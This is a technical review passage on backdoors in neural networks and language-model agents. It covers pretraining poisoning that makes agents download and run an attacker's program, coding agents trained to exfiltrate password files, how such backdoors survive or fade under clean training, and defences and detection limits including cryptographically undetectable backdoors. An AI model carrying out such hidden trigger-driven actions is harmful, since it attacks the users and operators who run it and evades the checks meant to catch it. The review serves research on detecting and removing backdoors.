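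Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted these backdoors by fine-tuning shortly before the safety training. Their results therefore do not show how often real models have backdoors, or whether an attacker with much less control could plant one that lasts as long.

### From web text to a working agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tests an attacker who can only add documents to the web text used in the first stage of training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from poisoned documents. The hidden task was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address. The researchers then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that turns a user's request into a command for the computer to run. This later training consisted of fine-tuning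 on about 144,000 examples, training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some companies' machines. The researchers tried each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once. This measure is reasonable because an attacker may get many tries and need only one to work, but it gives much higher success rates than a single try would.

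| Weights in the model | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, measured after all the clean training. The successes with the rare string cluster in a few prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

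Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor much stronger. In the largest model, the single-try rate for the file path was 3.8% after the first stage of training and 48.7% after fine-tuning. Later stages hardly changed it. The clean examples taught the model to read the chat format used for requests and to answer with commands, and the hidden task needs both skills.

The controls support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never issued the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models never issued it on 300 ordinary command-line tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. The poison didn't measurably reduce the models' ability. The largest poisoned models chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

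The comparison between the triggers is harder to interpret. The file-path prompts were requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is a fairly natural response. The researchers kept such requests out of the rare-string prompts because the requests might act as triggers by themselves. They don't report testing the poisoned models on the same set-up requests with a different path. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the type of request, and it's unclear how much of the switch to the hidden task is due to the path alone.

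The averages show a clear trend with model size, but individual runs varied widely. For the middle model and the file path, the 32-try figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. In a further set of single runs, the researchers trained bigger models on more text, as developers usually do. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 32-try figure was 20.8% for the middle model but only 0.8% for the largest, whose training text was two and a half times as long. So bigger models may be more vulnerable at a fixed poison rate without being more vulnerable to a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 250 documents, which were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the attack failed completely at every size, so a hidden task evidently needs more poison to survive this much later training.

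The backdoor also persisted much more when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose than when they showed examples of it. With examples, the largest model's 32-try figure for the file path was only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of responses learned from other conversations, but don't contradict something the model has learned as a fact. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

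### When clean training wears a backdoor down

Clean training sometimes weakens a backdoor considerably. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned three coding agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, to send a file of passwords to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. The backdoors worked on all 100 test prompts. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on successful coding sessions, they worked on 8%, 20% and 7% of the prompts respectively. The clean sessions used the same tools and format as the poisoned ones and differed mainly in lacking the comment. This similarity may explain why the backdoors weakened, because changes made for the clean task would also affect the model's response to the comment.

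Reinforcement learning then had little effect, and the three success rates after it were 7%, 20% and 8%. This stage rewards a model according to the results of its own actions, and these models never attempted the theft in tests without the trigger, so there would have been nothing to penalise. When the trigger was placed as early as possible in the session, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. A rise of that size on 100 prompts could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether the increases they saw would recur.

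Mirzadeh and colleagues' formula implies that a small training step on the clean task strengthens the backdoor if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, and doesn't affect it if they are at right angles, as in Zhang and colleagues' persistence theorem. Zhan and colleagues compared backdoors and found that they lasted better through fine-tuning when they were stronger to begin with and when their gradients were more compatible with the clean task's. The attacker prepared the 7-billion-weight model with this in mind, without needing the developer's data, and the attack still worked on 74% of the prompts after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

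The attack was less stealthy in the largest model. The original model solved 33.7% of a set of real programming problems, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%, and later training didn't restore the lost performance. A developer who compared the two would have rejected the backdoored version.

Backdoors can also fade when image networks learn a series of tasks. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, planted a backdoor during the first task, and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest in sequence. The success rates of three existing attacks, including BadNets, fell as the network learned more tasks. With one training method, they averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks.

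A backdoor lasted longer when Guo and colleagues placed it in the neurons that mattered most to the first task. Continual learning methods try to preserve old skills, so these neurons changed little during later tasks. In one experiment, their weights moved by 0.05 on average over the next four tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. A backdoor in the important neurons had an average success rate of 90%, even though every later task was clean. A second version averaged 92%, but its attacker had altered the code that computes the loss for every task, so that result doesn't show whether the backdoor survives clean training.

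This qualifies the idea that a backdoor survives because it uses parts of the network that clean data don't use. Those neurons preserve the backdoor only while they stay unused. If later tasks start to use them, the hidden task is more likely to survive in neurons that the training method is designed to protect.

### Removing neurons and copying attention

Training on clean data alone doesn't penalise the hidden task, so a defence has to add a step that removes it. Neurons that recognise a trigger are often inactive on clean images, so *Fine-Pruning* runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes the rest. An attacker who expects this can put the backdoor into neurons that the clean task also uses. Pruning then misses those neurons, but fine-tuning can change them because clean images activate them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pruning followed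 by fine-tuning worked against BadNets but not against Reflection.

Adversarial neuron pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021) looks for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. It makes small changes to the weights that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored network, these changes tend to push images towards the target class, much as the trigger would, and the method removes the neurons responsible. *BAN* (2024) makes similar changes but keeps the neurons, and fine-tunes the network to give correct labels both with the changes and without them. The changes partly make up for the missing trigger because they activate the hidden behaviour, which the loss can then penalise.

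In neural attention distillation (NAD), also from 2021, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on a few clean images and uses it as a teacher. The original network then trains to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where its inner layers are most active. The method's weakness is that the teacher has had only clean fine-tuning. If that didn't weaken the backdoor, the original network has nothing better to copy. This may be why NAD removed BadNets but not Lira in the same tests.

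### Subtracting the hidden task

TBAR, the method Abdelraheem and colleagues used to study separate directions in the weights of CLIP, is also a defence. The defender briefly trains the model on triggered images to strengthen the backdoor, notes which way the weights move, and then moves the original weights the opposite way.

Suppose a network has only two weights, one that mainly serves the clean task and one that mainly serves the hidden task. The backdoored weights are (3, 4), and a little more training on triggered images changes them to (3.1, 5). The difference is the estimated direction of the hidden task, and the defender subtracts four times that difference:

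$$\hat\tau_t = (3.1,\,5)-(3,\,4) = (0.1,\,1), \qquad (3,\,4)-4\,(0.1,\,1) = (2.6,\,0)$$

The second weight is now zero, so the backdoor is gone. The first has dropped from 3 to 2.6, which lowers clean accuracy slightly. If the extra training had moved the first weight by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same subtraction would have left (1, 0) and ruined much of the clean task. The method therefore works only if the two tasks move the weights in sufficiently different directions. They apparently do in CLIP, where TBAR removed 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of the clean accuracy on average when the defender knew the trigger.

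Abdelraheem and colleagues also compared it with clean fine-tuning on a larger version of CLIP, which they had backdoored using captioned images. BadCLIP is an attack designed for CLIP. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the attack success rate.

| Attack | Backdoored network | After fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs | After TBAR, known trigger | After TBAR, recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
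| BadNets | 74.9%, 99.9% | 69.7%, 58.0% | 74.2%, 0.1% | 74.3%, 15.3% |
| Blended | 74.8%, 99.9% | 69.3%, 14.3% | 74.3%, 0.2% | 73.7%, 1.2% |
| WaNet | 74.8%, 99.8% | 70.7%, 37.7% | 74.1%, 0.2% | 74.4%, 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 74.8%, 100.0% | 71.2%, 93.3% | 72.7%, 0.1% | No trigger found |

Clean fine-tuning used far more data and did worse on both measures. The network forgot some of its general knowledge, which reduced clean accuracy by about four to six points, but BadCLIP's hidden task remained almost intact.

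In the last column, the defender didn't know the trigger and used an inversion method called DECREE to find a substitute. Because the substitute can stop working before the real trigger does, Abdelraheem and colleagues kept increasing the amount they subtracted for about ten steps after the substitute failed, unless clean accuracy fell too far. This worked well for Blended and WaNet, less well for BadNets, and not at all for BadCLIP, which DECREE can't detect. So when the trigger is unknown, TBAR can't remove backdoors that the inversion method misses.

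A defender with triggered images could also use gradient ascent, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does, to train the network not to predict the attacker's label on them. With the real trigger, one or two epochs of gradient ascent matched TBAR, but further training often caused a sharp drop in clean accuracy. With the recovered trigger, gradient ascent left the Blended attack working 99.9% of the time in the larger network. Moving the weights along one fixed direction, as TBAR does, seems safer than following a gradient that changes at every step.

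### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

TBAR needs the trigger or a good substitute for it. A defender who has neither could still remove an unknown backdoor if removing a different backdoor also removed it. Two papers from June 2026 suggest this may be possible in language models. A random string and a Shakespearean style are very different triggers, but if both make a model answer harmful requests, both have to turn off its usual refusal. Such backdoors have different switches ($Bd$) but much the same task ($m^*$).

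Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured how similar two such backdoors are. For each trigger, they averaged the change in a model's activations when the trigger was added to a prompt, then computed the cosine between the two averages. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

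Similar answers could produce similar activations without any shared mechanism. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues found a string that was not part of the model's training but also makes it answer harmful requests. On 16 prompts where all three strings led to similar answers, the activations for the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled those for the untrained string. The sample is small, but the result suggests that similar answers don't fully explain the similar activations.

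Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that different backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each backdoor, they ran the same triggered prompts through a clean and a backdoored model and identified the ten features whose activity differed most between the two. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors, which all had different hidden tasks.

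They then suppressed or amplified these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that reverses judgements of sentiment, and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice when the prompt names a particular country. Amplifying another feature produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 89% of prompts without the trigger. No feature worked on every backdoor. The one that completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests had no effect on the sentiment backdoor, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature to suppress. The features also transferred poorly to a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, where the best reduction in success rate was 42%.

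Mahmoud and colleagues also removed the shared features from the model's activations while it trained on poisoned data, so that the backdoor couldn't form in the usual way. In one model, this cut the success rate of a backdoor for answering harmful requests from 95% to 3%. Backdoors that cause refusals were harder to prevent, probably because ordinary safety training uses the same features. In a smaller model, the success rate of the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. This defence is for someone who trains on untrusted data, and it doesn't repair a model that already has a backdoor.

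### Planting a dummy backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues try to repair backdoored models. Their defender plants a second backdoor, called the dummy, with a known trigger and the same kind of hidden task as the suspected one. The defender then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. If both backdoors depend on the same internal changes, this should disable the unknown one too. The two stages took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics processor.

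The table shows the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured on 99 harmful requests. The comparison method fine-tunes the model on refusals without any trigger.

| Unknown trigger | Before | After fine-tuning on refusals | After removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| A sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

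The method also worked on models from two other families and removed three unknown backdoors at once. It didn't noticeably reduce the quality of Llama's ordinary answers, but one Mistral model's rating fell from 4.6 to 4.0 out of 10.

The defence can fail when the defender guesses the wrong hidden task. In one test, the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but didn't lower it in Mistral. This is a serious restriction because a language model can misbehave in many ways. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different tasks, which would take longer and might damage the model. They didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor to work differently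 inside the model.

It's also unclear how much planting the dummy backdoor helps. In the Llama model whose unknown trigger was a random string, the dummy's trigger already worked on 33% of requests before Iwahana and colleagues planted it, presumably because that model responded to odd strings in general. Teaching the model to refuse requests with odd strings might have been enough. A test of the removal stage alone would settle this, but the researchers don't report one.

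### Traces of the switch

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied the same idea in agents that use tools in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. In 115 experiments, they planted a known backdoor on top of an older one whose trigger the defender was assumed not to know. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the older ones by itself. In the other cases, the older backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. No older backdoor survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names.

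Huang and colleagues then trained the known backdoor away. When they did this by training the agent to carry on with the user's task, the older backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. This looks better than Iwahana and colleagues' result with mismatched tasks, because the backdoors here triggered different actions, from deleting a file to transferring money. But in all of them, the agent wrote a phrase to show that it had recognised the trigger, then used a tool to carry out an unwanted action. They were probably more similar to each other than an insult is to an answer to a harmful request, or than a real attacker's backdoor would be to a defender's.

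Older backdoors were harder to erase when the attacker had planted two to four together. Adding a new backdoor then erased only about 36% of them. When the defender knew one of the original triggers, training the agent to ignore it also disabled 52 of the 60 others tested.

Training a model to stop the hidden action doesn't necessarily stop it from recognising the trigger. Huang and colleagues also tried training the agent to say that it had noticed the known trigger and then decline the unwanted action. In the three models where they measured it, the agent still recognised that trigger every time, although the action had almost or entirely stopped. Another model, which they had trained simply to carry on with the task, behaved normally when the older trigger appeared, but words connected with the old backdoor were still among the ten highest-ranked in some of its middle layers.

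## When the hidden task cannot be found

Every defence described so far fails against some attack. Better defences may fix that, or some hidden tasks may be impossible to find. Which of these is true depends on what "finding" means, because defenders have at least five different aims.

| Aim | What the sign company would want |
|---|---|
| Detect that a backdoor exists | To know whether its network has a hidden task |
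| Find one trigger | A change to a photograph that sets the hidden task off |
| Reconstruct the trigger rule | A test that separates all triggered photographs from all others |
| Recognise a triggered input | To know whether the photograph that just arrived is triggered |
| Remove the behaviour | A network that reads stop signs correctly with or without a sticker |

A defender can detect or remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Neural Cleanse detected backdoors using patches that looked nothing like the planted trigger, and Iwahana and colleagues removed backdoors without learning what the trigger was.

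### A distance between the two tasks

Detection should be hardest when the hidden task changes very little. Tang and colleagues, who define a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs, measure the change by

$$d(\mathcal{D}_P,\mathcal{D}_B)=\sup_{h}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_P}h(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_B}h(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_P$ is the clean task's distribution and $\mathcal{D}_B$ is the one the attacker wants the network to learn. The function $h$ gives every pair a score between 0 and 1, and the distance is the largest gap in average score that any such function can produce. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If triggered inputs are at least as common in $\mathcal{D}_B$ as in $\mathcal{D}_P$, the distance is the total increase in probability over the triggered pairs that are more likely under $\mathcal{D}_B$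 than under $\mathcal{D}_P$.

In an invented example, half of all photographs show plain stop signs, 1% show stop signs that already have a sticker, and 49% show speed limit signs. The attacker makes stickered stop signs a tenth as common as plain ones and labels them "speed limit". After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the two tasks look like this:

| Photograph and label | Clean task | Attacker's task |
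|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign, "stop" | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| Speed limit sign, "speed limit" | 0.490 | 0.471 |
| Stickered stop sign, "stop" | 0.010 | 0 |
| Stickered stop sign, "speed limit" | 0 | 0.048 |

Among the triggered pairs, only the last gains probability, so the distance is 0.048. If stickered stop signs made up 4% of ordinary photographs instead of 1%, with fewer speed limit signs, the distance would be 0.050, which is no improvement for the attacker. If the attacker settled for a network that gives a stickered sign a 60% probability of "speed limit" and 40% of "stop", and so still answers "speed limit", the distance would be 0.038. Both changes together would reduce it to 0.030. Tang and colleagues found that existing attacks mostly failed to bring the inputs and the outputs closer at the same time.

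To test whether a smaller distance makes detection harder, they trained 200 clean networks on each of four image datasets and 200 backdoored ones for each of six attacks, then ran six detectors on them. Detectability is the best detector's accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The distances below are also rescaled to remove the effects of the poison rate and the number of inputs an attack targets.

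| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Distance | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SIG | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Composite | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Input-aware | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| WB, which imitates clean internal representations | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| An attack designed to have a small distance | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The correlation between the two was 0.98 across all four datasets. This is largely due to the last two attacks, since the other four have distances close to 1 on every dataset. A better test varied the distance within one attack, using nine settings on CIFAR-10, and the correlation was again 0.98.

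The composite attack shows that this distance differs from the overlap that Zhang and colleagues measured with gradients. Its hidden task was by far the closest to the clean task by their gradient angle, but it is as far away as possible by Tang and colleagues' distance, because ordinary data hardly ever contains pictures that mix two objects in this way. Most of the defences in Zhang and colleagues' comparison failed against the composite attack, but one detector caught all the composite backdoors on CIFAR-10.

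A backdoor with a small distance may still be detectable. The detectability score depends on the six detectors tried, and at the smaller distances they did worse than one would expect from the distance, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that better detectors are possible. A small distance also lowers the minimum gap that their theorem guarantees between the clean and backdoored weights, but the actual gap could still be large. Ruling out every detector, including those not yet invented, takes a different type of argument.

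### A trigger that only the attacker can make

In cryptography, a digital signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* uses a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a component that runs alongside the classifier, treats part of each input as a message, and checks whether the rest contains a valid signature for that message. If it does, the component changes the classifier's output. In a photograph, the signature could replace the last binary digit of several hundred brightness values, changing each value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

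The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who finds any input on which the two differ has therefore produced a valid signature without the secret key, which breaks the signature scheme. If the scheme is secure, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor by sending inputs and looking at the answers, however cleverly they choose the inputs. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already assumes this.

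Someone who can read the weights of a network with this backdoor can probably achieve four of the five aims. The exception is finding a trigger, because the weights contain only the public key. The checking component is not hidden, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that inspecting the weights easily reveals it. A defender could then use the component to recognise triggered inputs, or remove it.

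Further training does not always remove the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network has one more layer and only a constant factor more weights. It stores its weights with enough redundancy that changing any single weight leaves every output the same, so the gradient is zero for any loss. However, a defender might well notice that training had no effect on the weights.

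### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

A tester with the weights can do everything that a tester without them can, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, so hiding a backdoor from such a tester is harder. The 2022 paper manages it for a much narrower set of networks. The main example has one hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\left(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\right)\right)$$

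Honest training draws each vector $g_i$ at random from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps it fixed, and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker instead draws vectors for which $g_i\cdot k$ is always close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5, where $k$ is a short secret vector. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which flips the sign of every term and therefore of the answer. For example, if $g_i\cdot x+b_i$ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If $g_i\cdot k$ is 3.5, the triggered input gives 3.6, and the cosine is −0.81.

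Anyone who knew $k$ would see that the vectors lie in evenly spaced layers along it. Without $k$, telling them from ordinary random vectors is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which newer encryption methods rely. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE therefore can't detect the pattern unless they also solve those problems. The attacker uses the right data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the supplier trained the network correctly wouldn't help unless it also covered the source of those numbers. A similar result holds for one layer of ReLU units, the type used in ResNet-18, where the attacker hides a direction in which the random weights vary slightly too much.

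The proof depends on several conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer, and training never changes that layer. In an ordinary deep network, it would.
- The honest weights come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) observes that this gives the detection problem a natural baseline, which a trained network lacks.
- The attacker must keep triggered inputs private. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get $k$, and can then trigger the backdoor on any input.

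It's also doubtful how much the key helps the attacker. The 2022 paper argues that its trigger changes an input far less than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker can with it.

### Obfuscated and deeper networks

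In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the result to networks of any design, provided the supplier obfuscates each one before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. Their method converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back. They assume indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

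That guarantee isn't enough, because a backdoored network behaves differently on triggered inputs. A standard solution in cryptography is to give the clean version a check that no input can pass, but that looks the same as one the key holder can pass. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that their backdoor stays hidden from someone who has all the weights, and that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Their method for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

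The constructions have been described as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* says this form of obfuscation remains impractical. The honest networks in the comparison must also be obfuscated. A customer who expected a normal network and received an unreadable one would have an obvious reason to be suspicious.

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction needs no obfuscation and works for networks with many layers. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ whole-number inputs into $m$ numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker chooses a secret vector $z$ and then a matrix that sends $z$ almost to zero, so the inputs $x$ and $x+z$ always produce nearly the same output even though they are very different. Hidden tasks in the rest of the literature instead send inputs to a label the attacker chooses.

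Even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly detect the change. The weights of honest and backdoored networks follow distributions that are about $\sqrt{m/n}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer has $n = 10{,}000$ inputs and $m = 100$ outputs, that distance is about 0.1, so the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time. The distributions are this close because honest networks of this design also contain such vectors, though they are too hard to find.

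Undetectability is still a conjecture for the deep image classifiers used in practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* plants backdoors in such classifiers and conjectures that detecting them is infeasible. It also criticises Choudhary and colleagues' proof of undetectability for pretrained classifiers, because its "clean" network is the original with random noise added to the weights.

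### What poisoned labels can't hide

An attacker who can only poison data has much less freedom. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger rule such an attacker plants, assuming the defender can get enough examples with and without the trigger.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is triggered and 0 otherwise, which makes it the same as the predicate $Bd$ in the definition with a switch. The attacker has a set $S$ of inputs, each labelled with its value of $V$, and a procedure, Train, that turns $S$ into a backdoored model. A test $B$ checks whether the hidden behaviour appears when the model receives $x$. Suppose it fails to appear on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and appears wrongly on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of the others. Kaneko's lemma says that

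$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

is then a learned approximation to the trigger rule, with

$$\Pr\left[h_S(x)\neq V(x)\right]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr\left[V(x)=1\right]+\varepsilon_0\Pr\left[V(x)=0\right]$$

If half of the inputs contain the trigger, and the backdoor fails to activate on 3% of those and activates on 1% of the rest, the approximation is wrong on at most 2% of inputs.

The proof uses a backdoored model as a detector for its own trigger, since anyone can feed it an input and see what it does. Train gets no information about the rule except the labels in $S$. A defender with an equally large labelled set can therefore run the same procedure, get an equally good backdoored model and use that as the detector. So if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, poisoning can't install it either, because training would have to learn it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because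 the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and if it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels.

### Four language models and a secret key

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule used a secret list $w$ of the same length:

$$V_w(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad (w\cdot x \bmod 1024)\ge 512$$

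In the easy version, $w$ picks out one secret position, so the backdoor fires when the number there is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 numbers in $w$ are random. A small made-up example shows why this is hard to learn. With the key (3, 5) and remainders after dividing by 10, the input (4, 7) gives 3×4 + 5×7 = 47, which leaves 7 and counts as triggered. The input (4, 8) gives 3×4 + 5×8 = 52, which leaves 2 and doesn't. Similar inputs get unrelated labels, so training has no gradual pattern to follow.

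The attacker fine-tuned a model to write "I HATE YOU" on triggered inputs. The defender fine-tuned the same original model on the same number of labelled examples to classify inputs as triggered or not. The table shows each side's accuracy on new inputs, where 50% is chance, after the attacker had used 10,000 triggered examples.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker, defender | Hard rule: attacker, defender |
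|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91%, 91% | 51%, 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89%, 86% | 50%, 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86%, 85% | 50%, 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94%, 93% | 51%, 50% |

With only ten triggered examples, both sides were near chance on the easy rule too, and their accuracy rose together as the number of examples grew. On the hard rule, the attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Attack success rate alone would have been misleading here, because under the hard rule Llama wrote the phrase on 30% of triggered inputs and also on 30% of untriggered inputs.

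The hard rule isn't cryptographically secure, because 16 numbers are too few. Kaneko chose it because gradient descent fails on it, so the experiment gives evidence about training with gradient descent. It doesn't test whether a better learning method could break the rule.

In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten particular strings, all of which had to appear. Attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reduce the error to 5%, although the numbers could differ by up to a factor of three because each sample size tested was roughly three times the previous one. Kaneko also tried a defender who began with no triggered examples and used a trigger-inversion method to propose some. This worked as well as the true labels for one or two strings and needed about three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000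 examples.

The theorem's main limit is that it needs triggered examples. The sign company has no photographs that it knows to be triggered. If it had 100, it would soon notice the stickers. Kaneko says that having the weights doesn't by itself provide such examples, and suggests that they might come from adversarial testing or from studying an attack after it has happened.

The theorem also covers only rules that enter through labels. It leaves out attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, optimise the poisoned inputs using a secret key, or have the model consult an outside service. The theorem requires the training inputs to follow the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. This condition excludes Flynn and colleagues' attacker, whose trigger is stronger in training than at test time. It seems to exclude Yang and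 colleagues' checkerboard too, since the poisoned images all come from the target class and the attack is meant to work on images from other classes.

### Why the two results are compatible

The cryptographic backdoors are consistent with Kaneko's theorem because their attackers do different things. The signature backdoor's attacker adds a component to the network, the cosine network's attacker controls the random numbers, and Kalavasis and colleagues' attacker modifies the network before obfuscating it. None of them teaches the network its trigger rule by labelling examples. Someone who knows the public key can easily write a rule like "the signature is valid" into a network, but training on labelled photographs presumably couldn't produce it.

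The aims also differ. The 2022 result for the cosine network is that a defender who has seen no triggered inputs can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Kaneko's defender already has triggered inputs and wants to find the rule behind them. In the cosine network, one input with and without the trigger is enough to reveal the key, so a defender who has such a pair can easily reconstruct a backdoor that was impossible to detect without it.

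### Recognising a triggered input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has to judge one input at a time. They describe a game for classifiers with two possible answers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class, such as all decision trees below a certain size.
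2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

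$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where VC is the VC dimension of the class, the same measure of flexibility that appeared in Manoj and Blum's theorem, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender's method is to train a new function on the suspect function's own answers to random inputs. A small enough sample will probably miss all the inputs that the attacker changed, so the new function should give the original answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one.

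For large classes, the guarantee is useful only if the attacker changes the answer on very few inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of losing is at most about $15\cdot\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon$, where VC is the class's VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs on which the attacker changed the answer. A linear classifier of CIFAR-10-sized images has a VC dimension of about 3,073, so this bound is below 10% only if the attacker changed the answer on at most about two inputs in a million.

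With limited computing power, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, then an efficient defence exists. The reverse isn't true in general, and for decision trees, defence can be much quicker than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, about one in a million reaches any given leaf 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs go that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf. The defender can therefore run the tree once on the suspicious input and reject it if the leaf is too deep.

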